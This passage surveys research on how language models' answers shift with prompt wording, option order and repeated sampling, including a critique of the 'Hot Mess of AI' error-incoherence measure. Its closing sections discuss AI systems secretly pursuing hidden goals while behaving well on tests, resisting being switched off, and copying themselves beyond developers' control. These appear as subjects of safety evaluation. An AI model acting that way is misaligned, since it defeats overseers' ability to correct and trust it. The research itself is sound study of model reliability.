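Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure this hidden movement directly. Let $a_i$ be the share of prompt versions under which a model answers question $i$ correctly, and let $a$ be the average of these shares. The variance of correctness over all questions and prompts then splits into two parts:

$$a(1-a) = \operatorname{Var}(a_i) + \operatorname{mean}\big[a_i(1-a_i)\big]$$

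The first part reflects how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second reflects changes in correctness on the same question. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. Suppose a model always gets one question right, always gets another wrong, and gets each of two others right with half of the prompts. The total variance is 0.25 and each part is 0.125, so the brittleness score is one half.

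Romanou and colleagues report scores of roughly one half for most of the open models they tested, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran each prompt once, so randomness between runs counts as sensitivity to the prompt. They note that harsher changes to the prompts would raise the scores.

The students' grades can be put on the same scale. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which is the agreement above chance calculated for Qwen3 earlier, extended to 12 answers per question. With 12 templates, the brittleness score equals

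$$\frac{11}{12}(1-\kappa)$$

Their values of $\kappa$ for the six benchmarks run from 0.67 to 0.79, which gives brittleness scores between 0.19 and 0.30. The two papers therefore report similar figures for capable models, although one calls sensitivity largely an artefact and the other calls it substantial. The Qwen3 models' agreement of just over 0.5 on reworded GSM8K questions corresponds to a brittleness score of nearly 0.5, similar to the scores of the open models in *Brittlebench*. Much of the dispute is over whether to judge a model by its average or by its answer to each question.

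### Typos, padding and paraphrases

The type of change matters a great deal. Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with four kinds of change. Word-level changes include typos, missing words and irregular spacing. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Added context includes a persona or an emotional appeal, and GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of each kind:

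| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

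Irregular spacing hurt Claude Opus 4.5 most, lowering its accuracy from 78.6% to 72.2%, while typos lowered it by 4.3 points. Few users make errors as severe as these. The typo setting targets about half of the words, and the spacing setting inserts up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. Paraphrases are much closer to what users do, and they lowered nearly every model's accuracy by about a point or less on average. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may even make questions easier by standardizing the language.

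GPT-5 is the exception. Its score fell by at least 3.5 points under every change except padding. Oddly, spaces around punctuation lowered it nearly as much as a full paraphrase did, so something other than the wording may have differed between these runs and the baseline.

Hua and colleagues' objection to rigid grading applies here too. The models had to put their choice inside an answer tag, and the grading program ignored answers anywhere else. With few-shot prompts and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, far below what random guessing would score on questions that mostly had four or five options. Many of its replies probably contained no answer the program could read.

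A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 left out questions where the program could not extract an answer. In that analysis, typos, missing words and irregular spacing lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. In the main results, the same three changes lowered it by an average of 5.1 points. The comparison is rough because the two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, but it suggests that failures to extract an answer caused a good part of the loss in the main results, and that the changes also made the model's answers somewhat less accurate. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the 2.8-point loss only slightly, to 2.4 points.

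Some formatting errors make an answer unusable. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the broken words into its code, such as "numbe r" for "number", so the program wouldn't run even if its logic was sound. A grader that forgave these errors would measure the model's reasoning more accurately but overstate how often users get working code.

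The effect on rankings also depends on the type of change. A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, though this includes cases where only two models with similar scores swapped places. In the zero-shot tests, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for quotation marks and line breaks.

### Does size remove the sensitivity?

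Romanou and colleagues reject the idea that sensitivity to prompts disappears as models get larger, and every model in their table loses accuracy when the prompt is changed. But larger models seem to lose somewhat less. Averaged over the four kinds of change, the loss was 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.7 for the 70B version. Among the Qwen3 models, it was 4.6 points at 4B, 6.6 at 8B and 3.6 at 32B. These differences are uncertain because they come from only six benchmarks. For word-level changes, the 95% interval for the loss runs from 5.0 to 17.5 points for Qwen3 4B and from 3.2 to 15.6 for the 32B model.

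Sadrieh also argues, mainly from older studies, that instability does not vanish with scale. In Cao and colleagues' results, the standard deviation across wordings rose from 0.133 for Llama-2-chat 7B to 0.156 for the 70B model, while the average score improved. Part of that rise may come from the better average, which left the scores more room to vary.

Sadrieh's own experiments suggest that size helps somewhat. He trained Llama models of 1B and 8B parameters and Qwen3 models of 0.6B and 8B on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 others with several human-written templates each. To avoid rewarding consistent failure, he measured the variance across templates only on questions that a model answered correctly with at least one template. With the best training methods, this variance was about 0.06 for the small models and below 0.03 for the large ones. Size may not explain the whole difference,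 because he updated all the weights of the small models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the large ones.

Averages hid much of the variation here as well. Sadrieh measured the gap between the best and worst templates both for a whole dataset and for each question. On average, the dataset-level gap was 54% smaller than the question-level gap, because a template that worked badly for one question often worked well for another.

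Sadrieh's results on grading run opposite to Hua and colleagues'. Differences between templates were smaller under log-likelihood scoring than under a word-overlap measure of the generated text. This is likely because log-likelihood scoring supplies the possible answers and compares only the probabilities the model assigns to them, which removes variation in how the model writes its reply. In Hua and colleagues' tests, some templates requested replies in a form that may not have matched the one the scorer required. Sadrieh prefers to grade generated text because a deployed model has to write its answer without a list of candidates. But word overlap can penalize a correct answer that uses different words, so his main measure may overstate the model's sensitivity to the template.

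Training can reduce this sensitivity. One of Sadrieh's methods computes a separate weight update for each template and, where the updates conflict, averages only those that agree with the dominant direction. This roughly halved the variance per question on the two small models. He also inspected six questions on which a conventionally trained 1B model had been especially unstable. With the new method, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

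## Reordering the options in multiple-choice questions

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question rarely changes its meaning, except with options such as "all of the above", whereas researchers have to check that a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original. Researchers measure order agreement with a permutation test, in which they ask the same question with its options in several orders and compare the content of the answers.

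Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so researchers usually test a sample. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses as many orders as there are options, arranged so that each option appears once in each position. Suppose a model picks Paris, the right answer, in three of four orders and Rome in the fourth. Its mode share is 0.75. Its answers differ in three of the six pairs of orders, so the flip rate is 0.5. Average accuracy is 0.75, but worst-case accuracy, which requires a right answer in every order, is zero.

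Averaging over option orders removes position bias from a score but does not make the model more consistent. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a dilemma between two values, with 20 runs in each order. It answered B all 40 times, so it chose each value in half the runs, the same average as a model with a balanced view.

### A preference for a place or for a letter

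Option A is usually listed first, so a bias toward the letter A looks the same as a bias toward the first position. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two with three separate changes: reversing the letters while the options stay in place, reversing the list while each option keeps its letter, and reversing the options while the letters stay in place.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which the chosen option changes. The first two columns show what would happen if a model always picked one letter or one place. The others show the results for Llama 2 chat models on Winogrande, whose questions have two options:

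| Change | Always one letter | Always one place | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 100 | 0 | 4.3 | 88.7 | 96.3 |
| List order only | 0 | 100 | 96.6 | 3.8 | 20.1 |
| Options under fixed letters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |

The 7B model nearly always picked the option in the same position, and the two larger models mostly picked the option with the same letter. All three scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

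PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to the order of the options than to the letters labelling them in 17 of 18 comparisons, but both had an effect. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gemini Pro changed its answer on 19% of questions when the letters were rearranged and on 32% when the options were reordered.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) named the option letters as a primary cause of models' bias toward certain options, because the bias fell notably when the researchers removed the letters and changed little when they shuffled them. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling and found that its effect varied too much between models to support that conclusion. Replacing the letters with rare symbols also changed the bias unpredictably. Even in the 2023 paper, removing the letters made two Llama 2 models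 slightly more biased on two benchmarks, perhaps because their preferences for letters and positions had partly cancelled each other out. Researchers therefore have to test each model and task to find out which preference dominates.

### The best and worst orders in 2023

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how far reordering could move the scores of GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. Two of their five tasks were logical deduction, which was easy for GPT-4, and abstract algebra, which was hard for both models. The accuracies, in percent, were:

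| Task | Model | Original order | Worst orders | Best orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | GPT-4 | 92.3 | 84.2 | 97.3 |
| Logical deduction | InstructGPT | 64.0 | 24.6 | 98.7 |
| Abstract algebra | GPT-4 | 57.0 | 27.0 | 80.0 |
| Abstract algebra | InstructGPT | 33.0 | 2.0 | 72.0 |

An ordinary test would not produce these extremes, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used the right answers to choose the orders. If they chose separately for each question, the gap between best and worst is the share of questions that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. For GPT-4, that share was 13% in logical deduction and 53% in abstract algebra. GPT-4 had the smaller gap of the two models on all five tasks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose the models to represent different sizes, but the models also differ in training.

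Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that order matters when a model is undecided between its top two or three options and a preference for some position determines which one it picks. In one sensitive question, the top options were "overpriced" and "expensive". The gap was also larger on tasks where the models made more errors. As weaker evidence, they report that the models answered "yes" for over 94% of the sensitive questions when asked whether more than one option could be highly probable. Without the figure for the other questions, this could simply mean that the models tend to say yes.

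### When the order decides

A small model of the choice shows how the conjecture would work. Let $d$ be the strength of a language model's preference for option X over option Y, in log-odds, and let $b$ be the advantage an option gets from being listed first. The probability of choosing X is

$$P(X \mid X\text{ first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}, \qquad P(X \mid Y\text{ first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}}$$

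With $b = 0.4$, a clear preference and a near-tie give:

| Preference for X | P(X), X first | P(X), Y first | Answer at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 2$ | 0.92 | 0.83 | X in both orders |
| $d = 0.1$ | 0.62 | 0.43 | Whichever comes first |

At temperature zero, the order decides the answer when $d$ lies between $-b$ and $b$. On the near-tie, someone who knows only the question can predict the answer with at most 50% accuracy, and also knowing the order and the size of the bias raises this to 100%. At temperature 1, knowing the order raises the best possible accuracy only from 52% to 60%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the random draw.

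One run can also show whether the model would give the same answer after the options are swapped. If it picks the second option despite its bias toward the first, the swap makes that answer more likely. If it picks the first option, it will give the same answer after the swap only if that answer's original log-odds exceed $2b$, which here means a probability above 0.69.

A model can therefore become less sensitive to order without losing its position bias. If a larger model has clearer preferences between options, fewer questions fall between $-b$ and $b$, even if $b$ stays the same.

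### Position bias from small models to the largest

The broadest recent test of size is by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time at temperature zero. Their measure is the difference between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies. The models ranged from Qwen3 1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Without a long reasoning mode, the differences in percentage points were:

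| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

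Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have significantly less position bias. The 1.7B model does stand out, and *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests models on illusions about time, likewise found the largest bias in the smallest model of each open family. But above 8B the direct answers show no steady improvement, and Qwen3 235B is nearly twice as biased as Qwen3 8B. Only with step-by-step reasoning does the bias fall at every step up in size within the Qwen3 family. (The 30B and 235B versions use only some of their parameters for each token, so total size is an imperfect guide to them.)

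Most models became more accurate overall when they answered directly after five worked examples in the prompt, but the 1.7B model's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if some letters are the correct answer more often than others.

A model with low bias in English can have much higher bias in another language. With step-by-step reasoning, the difference for Qwen3 32B was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and for GPT-5.2 it was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 3.4 or below in all five languages.

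These figures set only a lower limit on how much the order matters, because changes on individual questions can cancel out, as they did with paraphrases and templates. If accuracy is 70% with the correct answer at A and 62% with it at D, correctness changed on at least 8% of the questions, and possibly many more.

### Reasoning can reduce position bias or increase it

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the difference for six of Li and colleagues' eight models, left it unchanged for GPT-5.2 and raised it for DeepSeek-V3.2. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 had less position bias with its long reasoning mode on. DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias, and its accuracy fell slightly in that mode. Li and colleagues call thinking models "nearly immune" to position bias, but their evidence comes from only two models from one developer, and their measure misses changes that cancel out.

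*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for choices that reveal attitudes to risk. Its estimates of position bias, where zero means none and the sign gives the direction, were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

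If these estimates are in log-odds, like $b$ in the worked example, Llama would choose the favoured position between two equally attractive options 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% of the time with it. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may rationalize the bias. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka saw a similar effect in 2023. When they asked InstructGPT to explain before answering, it became less accurate on all five tasks, and its errors often favoured whichever of the top options came earlier in the list.

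Qwen3 8B appears in both recent studies. With reasoning, its difference on MMLU fell from 6.6 to 5.0 points, while its estimated bias in economic choices changed direction and grew, so the choice of models alone can't explain the conflict between the studies. On an exam question, a model can find evidence for one answer by reasoning, which can turn a near-tie into a clear preference. When two gambles are equally attractive, there is no such evidence, and an early lean toward the option in one position may grow as the model generates arguments for it.

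The measures also differ, and a larger estimate of position bias does not by itself mean that the order decides more choices. Reasoning generally made the economic choices more deterministic, so differences in value between the options also had more influence. In the worked example, doubling both $d$ and $b$ leaves every temperature-zero answer unchanged.

Reasoning does not always increase position bias when a question has no correct answer. Won and colleagues counted the dilemmas on which a model's most common answer letter was the same in both orders of the options. With reasoning on, the count fell slightly, from seven of 18 to four for Opus 4.8 and from five to three for Claude Sonnet 5. Switching from Anthropic's command-line tool to direct access, with reasoning off in both cases, reduced Opus's count more, from 11 to seven.

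The MMLU and economic tests both compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they can't show whether each additional step helps or hurts. Sorting a model's answers by length wouldn't settle this either, because models often write more on hard questions, where the order of the options matters more anyway.

### Training for order invariance

Liu and colleagues tried to remove order sensitivity from decision models, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. All ten existing models they tested lost accuracy when an answer counted as correct only if the model was right in every order tested, and the loss grew with the number of options. By this measure, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with 151. Part of this growth in the loss comes from the test, which required a model to be right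 in four orders with four options and in 151 orders with 151.

They then built a decision model from Qwen3-1.7B and compared eight remedies on seven datasets. The model's worst-case accuracy was 10.4 points below its average. Two of the remedies apply the same correction for each position to every question, which should work if $b$ is the same for all questions. Neither reduced the gap, and one widened it to 12.5 points. The position bias therefore seems to vary between questions, so a forecaster can't measure it once and apply the result to every question.

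Training on reshuffled options did little better. After four passes through the data, the gap was 9.5 points with a new order each time and 14.2 points with a fixed order. Shuffling therefore helped, but repeating the data seems to have undone most of the gain. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets also fell, from 59.5% to 57.1%.

A change to the model's architecture, called tree attention, removed the gap completely. In a transformer, each token normally draws on all the tokens before it, so how the model processes later options depends on the earlier ones. Tree attention lets an option's tokens draw only on the question and on earlier tokens of the same option, and gives every option the same starting position. A final token then draws on the question and all the options. The order can't affect the result, because each option has the same internal representation wherever it appears.

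When Liu and colleagues trained the model with tree attention, its average accuracy stayed at 67.9% and its worst-case accuracy rose from 57.5% to 67.9%. Adding tree attention without retraining lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. A 4B version trained the same way reached 74.3% in every order. These models only choose an option, so the results don't show whether a chatbot could write equally good reasoning under the same restriction.

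Order invariance also doesn't rule out near-ties between options. With $b = 0$ and $d = 0.1$, the model in the worked example picks X in both orders at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it picks Y 48% of the time.

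## Repeated sampling: how much of a model's error is inconsistency

If a researcher asks a model the same question again, any change in the answer comes from chance, whereas rewording the question or reordering its options changes the input. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used repeated answers to study how AI systems fail. A system that pursues a wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a "hot mess" goes wrong differently from one run to the next. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and has drawn more criticism than most work on consistency, partly because of what its main measure leaves out.

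### Bias and variance in one fixed model

Statisticians split the error of a prediction method into two parts. Bias is the error of the method's average prediction, and variance is the spread of single predictions around that average. They usually estimate both by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues kept one trained model fixed and took at least 30 answers to each question. For every question,

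$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

and error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

where the sums run over questions. At 0, the model never departs from its average behaviour, so all its errors are systematic. At 1, the average answer is right and every error is a departure from it.

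The main results measure error with the logarithms of the answer probabilities. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that when each answer is a single letter, this version comes close to something much simpler:

$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{\sum_i (1-\text{mode share}_i)}{\sum_i (1-\text{accuracy}_i)}$$

The numerator counts how often the model departs from its own most common answer, and the denominator counts how often it is wrong.

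Because the measure is a ratio, it can rise while a model becomes more consistent:

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Larger | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 80% |

The larger model varies less than half as much as the smaller one. Under the approximation, its accuracy is 90% instead of 60% and its average mode share is 0.92 instead of 0.80, so its next answer is easier to predict. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its systematic errors have fallen proportionally more than its inconsistent ones.

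On MMLU and GPQA, Hägele and colleagues got the 30 answers by sampling three with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance on these benchmarks therefore includes the effect of changing the examples, as well as differences between repeated answers to the same prompt. On the safety questions, they ran the same prompt 30 times.

### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of model size by giving 5,700 MMLU questions to the Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on. They sorted the questions into groups of equal size by how long the 32B model reasoned about them, because accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer.

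Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Bias fell with size at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Error-incoherence therefore fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. They found a similar pattern on GPQA. In two other open families, error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions tended to rise with size for Google's Gemma 3 but not for Meta's Llama 3.

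In the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's abstract stresses the exceptions. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five question groups, and he thinks the rising slopes for Qwen3 look like noise. One of the paper's authors replied that error-incoherence robustly increases with size in two of the three tests of size, a survey and a synthetic task. But neither tests repeated answers from a language model.

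In the survey, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single consistent goal explains their behaviour. The more intelligent the first group considered an entity, the less coherent the second group considered it. This is evidence about how people use the words "intelligent" and "coherent".

For the synthetic task, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The model receives its position as a string of digits and outputs the next step. They ran each model for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably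 over a long sequence.

The models used greedy decoding, so a second run from the same starting point would presumably have ended in the same place. The variance therefore appears to come from the different starting points. A model that always stops short of the lowest point makes the same kind of mistake every time, but if it approaches from different sides, its end points would scatter around the target, and the calculation would count most of that error as variance.

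### How accuracy drives the ratio

Graham and colleagues argue that rising accuracy alone can produce the trend on hard questions. When a model's most common answer is right, its bias is close to zero and nearly all of its error counts as variance, even if it rarely errs. A question that the model always gets wrong adds to the total error but not to the variance. As models grow and solve such questions, the total error falls and the ratio of variance to total error rises toward 1.

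They illustrate this with made-up votes on a question with three options. The last column below shows the result of the same test for another version of the measure that Hägele and colleagues used, the Brier score. In that version, variance is the chance that two samples disagree, and error is twice the error rate.

| Votes for the right answer | Votes for wrong answers | Error-incoherence (log version) | Error-incoherence (Brier version) |
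|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 and 0 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The first two models are equally consistent, with a mode share of 8/9, and differ only in whether their usual answer is right. The first model's score can be defended as a description of its errors, since they are all departures from a usual answer that is correct, but it is badly misleading as a description of the model. The Brier version separates a nearly always correct model from a random one much better, but it still depends heavily on accuracy.

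Graham and colleagues then used the raw answers of the three open families to compute four other measures on the hardest fifth of MMLU: the entropy over answers, the chance that two samples disagree, the rate of departures from the most common answer, and the rate of errors on questions the model usually gets right. In every family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, while error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The results on GPQA were the same.

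This confirms that the finding about size depends on the ratio rather than the variance, at least on exam questions. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues agree that variance falls as models grow, as does the other part of the error, but say they care more about what the errors look like than how often they occur. The four alternative measures don't settle what the errors look like either, because a more accurate model necessarily gives the same answer more often. Testing whether mistakes become more scattered requires looking at wrong answers alone. On reworded arithmetic problems, for instance, larger Qwen3 models were more likely to repeat the same wrong number.

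The fall in error-incoherence on easy questions could also be an artifact of mistakes in the answer keys, which Hägele and colleagues assume contain none. Suppose 2% of the easy questions have a wrong key and models of every size consistently give the correct answer to them. This adds 0.02 of pure bias at every size. If variance on the remaining questions falls from 0.04 to 0.005 as models grow, error-incoherence falls from 67% to 20%, even though every genuine error is still a lapse.

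### Longer reasoning and harder questions

Hägele and colleagues consider the link with longer reasoning their most robust finding. They tested three leading models of mid-2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on GPQA, SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. In SWE-bench, a model must fix real software faults through a series of actions, and the error is the share of automated tests that the repaired program fails. The safety questions include whether the model would resist being switched off, and the error is measured against the answer the question writers labelled safe.

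On all three, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which a model reasoned longer or took more actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, and length predicted it better than model size did.

Changes in accuracy don't explain this result. Accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, which by itself would tend to lower the ratio, and variance also rises in absolute terms, faster than bias. The more serious problem is that models reason longer on harder questions, so sorting by length also sorts by difficulty. The result may show only that models are less consistent on hard questions.

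Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare answers to the same question. They split each model's samples for a question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions than the median showed the same pattern.

This comparison controls for question difficulty, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency, because how a run goes also affects its length. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most failed runs go wrong early and then continue at length with plausible steps that fit the initial mistake. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer ones were less accurate even within a single problem. In Hägele and colleagues' data, accuracy barely differed between the halves,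 so long wrong runs can't be the whole explanation. A doubtful step could still make a run both longer and less predictable. Some questions may also allow a short argument for only one option but long arguments for several.

A better test is to change how long a model is allowed to reason. When Hägele and colleagues raised this reasoning budget, accuracy on GPQA improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget gives the model more chance to notice and correct its errors. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs, but it went in the opposite direction. Long reasoning is therefore a useful sign that a model's answer may not repeat, but it is poor evidence that less reasoning would make the model more consistent.

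Turning reasoning on also makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 8B and 32B on five benchmarks with reasoning on and off, took eight samples per problem, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA for the 8B model. Reasoning also reduces the number of errors, so the two modes fail on different sets of problems. But the effect remained when only problems that both modes failed at least twice were counted, in all nine comparisons with enough such problems.

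Hägele and colleagues measure something different from Althoubi. If a model gives the right answer, A, eight times and B twice, its error-incoherence by Hägele and colleagues' measure is 1 because both errors are lapses. By Althoubi's measure, the errors are perfectly consistent because both are B. Error-incoherence is more relevant to whether the model will fail, while Althoubi's measure is more relevant to what its wrong answer will be.

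### Averaging several answers

If errors vary from run to run, combining several runs should remove some of them. Hägele and colleagues tested this with 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. The model gave a probability for each option, and they averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. With $E$ answers in a group,

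$$\text{error}_E = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

Error-incoherence is therefore the share of a model's error that unlimited averaging would remove. In the worked example, averaging 32 answers would cut the smaller model's error from 0.40 to about 0.21 and the larger model's from 0.10 to about 0.02. The larger model has less to gain in absolute terms, but averaging removes almost all of its remaining variance.

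Most users take a majority vote instead, which raises accuracy on questions where the right answer is the most common one and lowers it on the rest. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote among many samples will nearly always be wrong, so voting makes the model more consistent but less accurate on that question.

In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, a vote among eight samples removed only about a quarter of the errors that models made with one sample, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed about 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, and none reliably did better than a plain vote.

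Voting cannot correct a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample. Althoubi cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who found that questions on which all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. Bias can still fall with size, since most of the improvement may come on questions that the smaller model got wrong often but not always.

Averaging is also hard to use when a model takes actions. A researcher can ask an exam question 32 times, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment usually can't try again. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to reduce variance in a similar way, though they tested only averaging.

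### From wrong answers to wrong goals

The paper's abstract predicts that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM's main objection is that the experiments can't support this prediction. He argues that a small model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias because it doesn't know chemistry, so its error doesn't show what it would try to achieve. He says the same about the synthetic task, where small models fail to reach the target because they lack the ability.

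He also notes that a ratio leaves out the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost maximally incoherent by this measure, but it rarely fails. In the comments on the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", though the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence". The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

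Another reply in defense of the link to goals is that a model secretly pursuing its own goal should produce the same unwanted outcome repeatedly, which would show up as bias. Developers train models to make fewer errors overall, not to reach a particular mix of bias and variance, so that mix could reveal whether models learn what to aim for before they learn to act reliably. This argument is reasonable for tasks where the hidden goal would change the outcome. But such a model might have every reason to answer exam questions correctly and fix software as asked, and then its errors on those tasks would give no evidence about the goal. Variation can also serve a goal, as it does for a poker player who has to be unpredictable.

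Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate what causes the inconsistency, and that they can say little about open-ended goals because measuring bias requires a defined right answer. They also believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what the developers wanted and what the training rewarded. Where there is such a mismatch, they expect it to dominate the error of highly capable models, because variance and the rest of the bias both shrink as capability grows. They therefore recommend more research on badly chosen training objectives.

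Hägele and colleagues' safety questions relate more closely to goals. In one example, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every run, but they picked this example because its variance was among the highest. They also removed the answer options, used a model to turn the free-form replies into numerical vectors, and measured how far apart the vectors were. The spread generally grew with the length of the reasoning. These vectors also reflect differences in phrasing and emphasis, so a larger spread doesn't necessarily mean that the replies contradict each other.

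Graham and colleagues tried to count only real contradictions. They point out that even a perfectly coherent agent may vary its answer if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference. To exclude both causes, they wrote 175 short questions, such as what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. They asked each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the replies into incompatible positions. For 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the average entropy over positions was 0.06 nats. That is about the average if three questions in ten each had one reply out of 20 that contradicted the others, and the remaining questions had none. The most consistent model took a single position on 94% of the questions and the least consistent on 71%. Graham and colleagues warn that they chose questions on which post-training gives models a clear position, which may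 favour these models.

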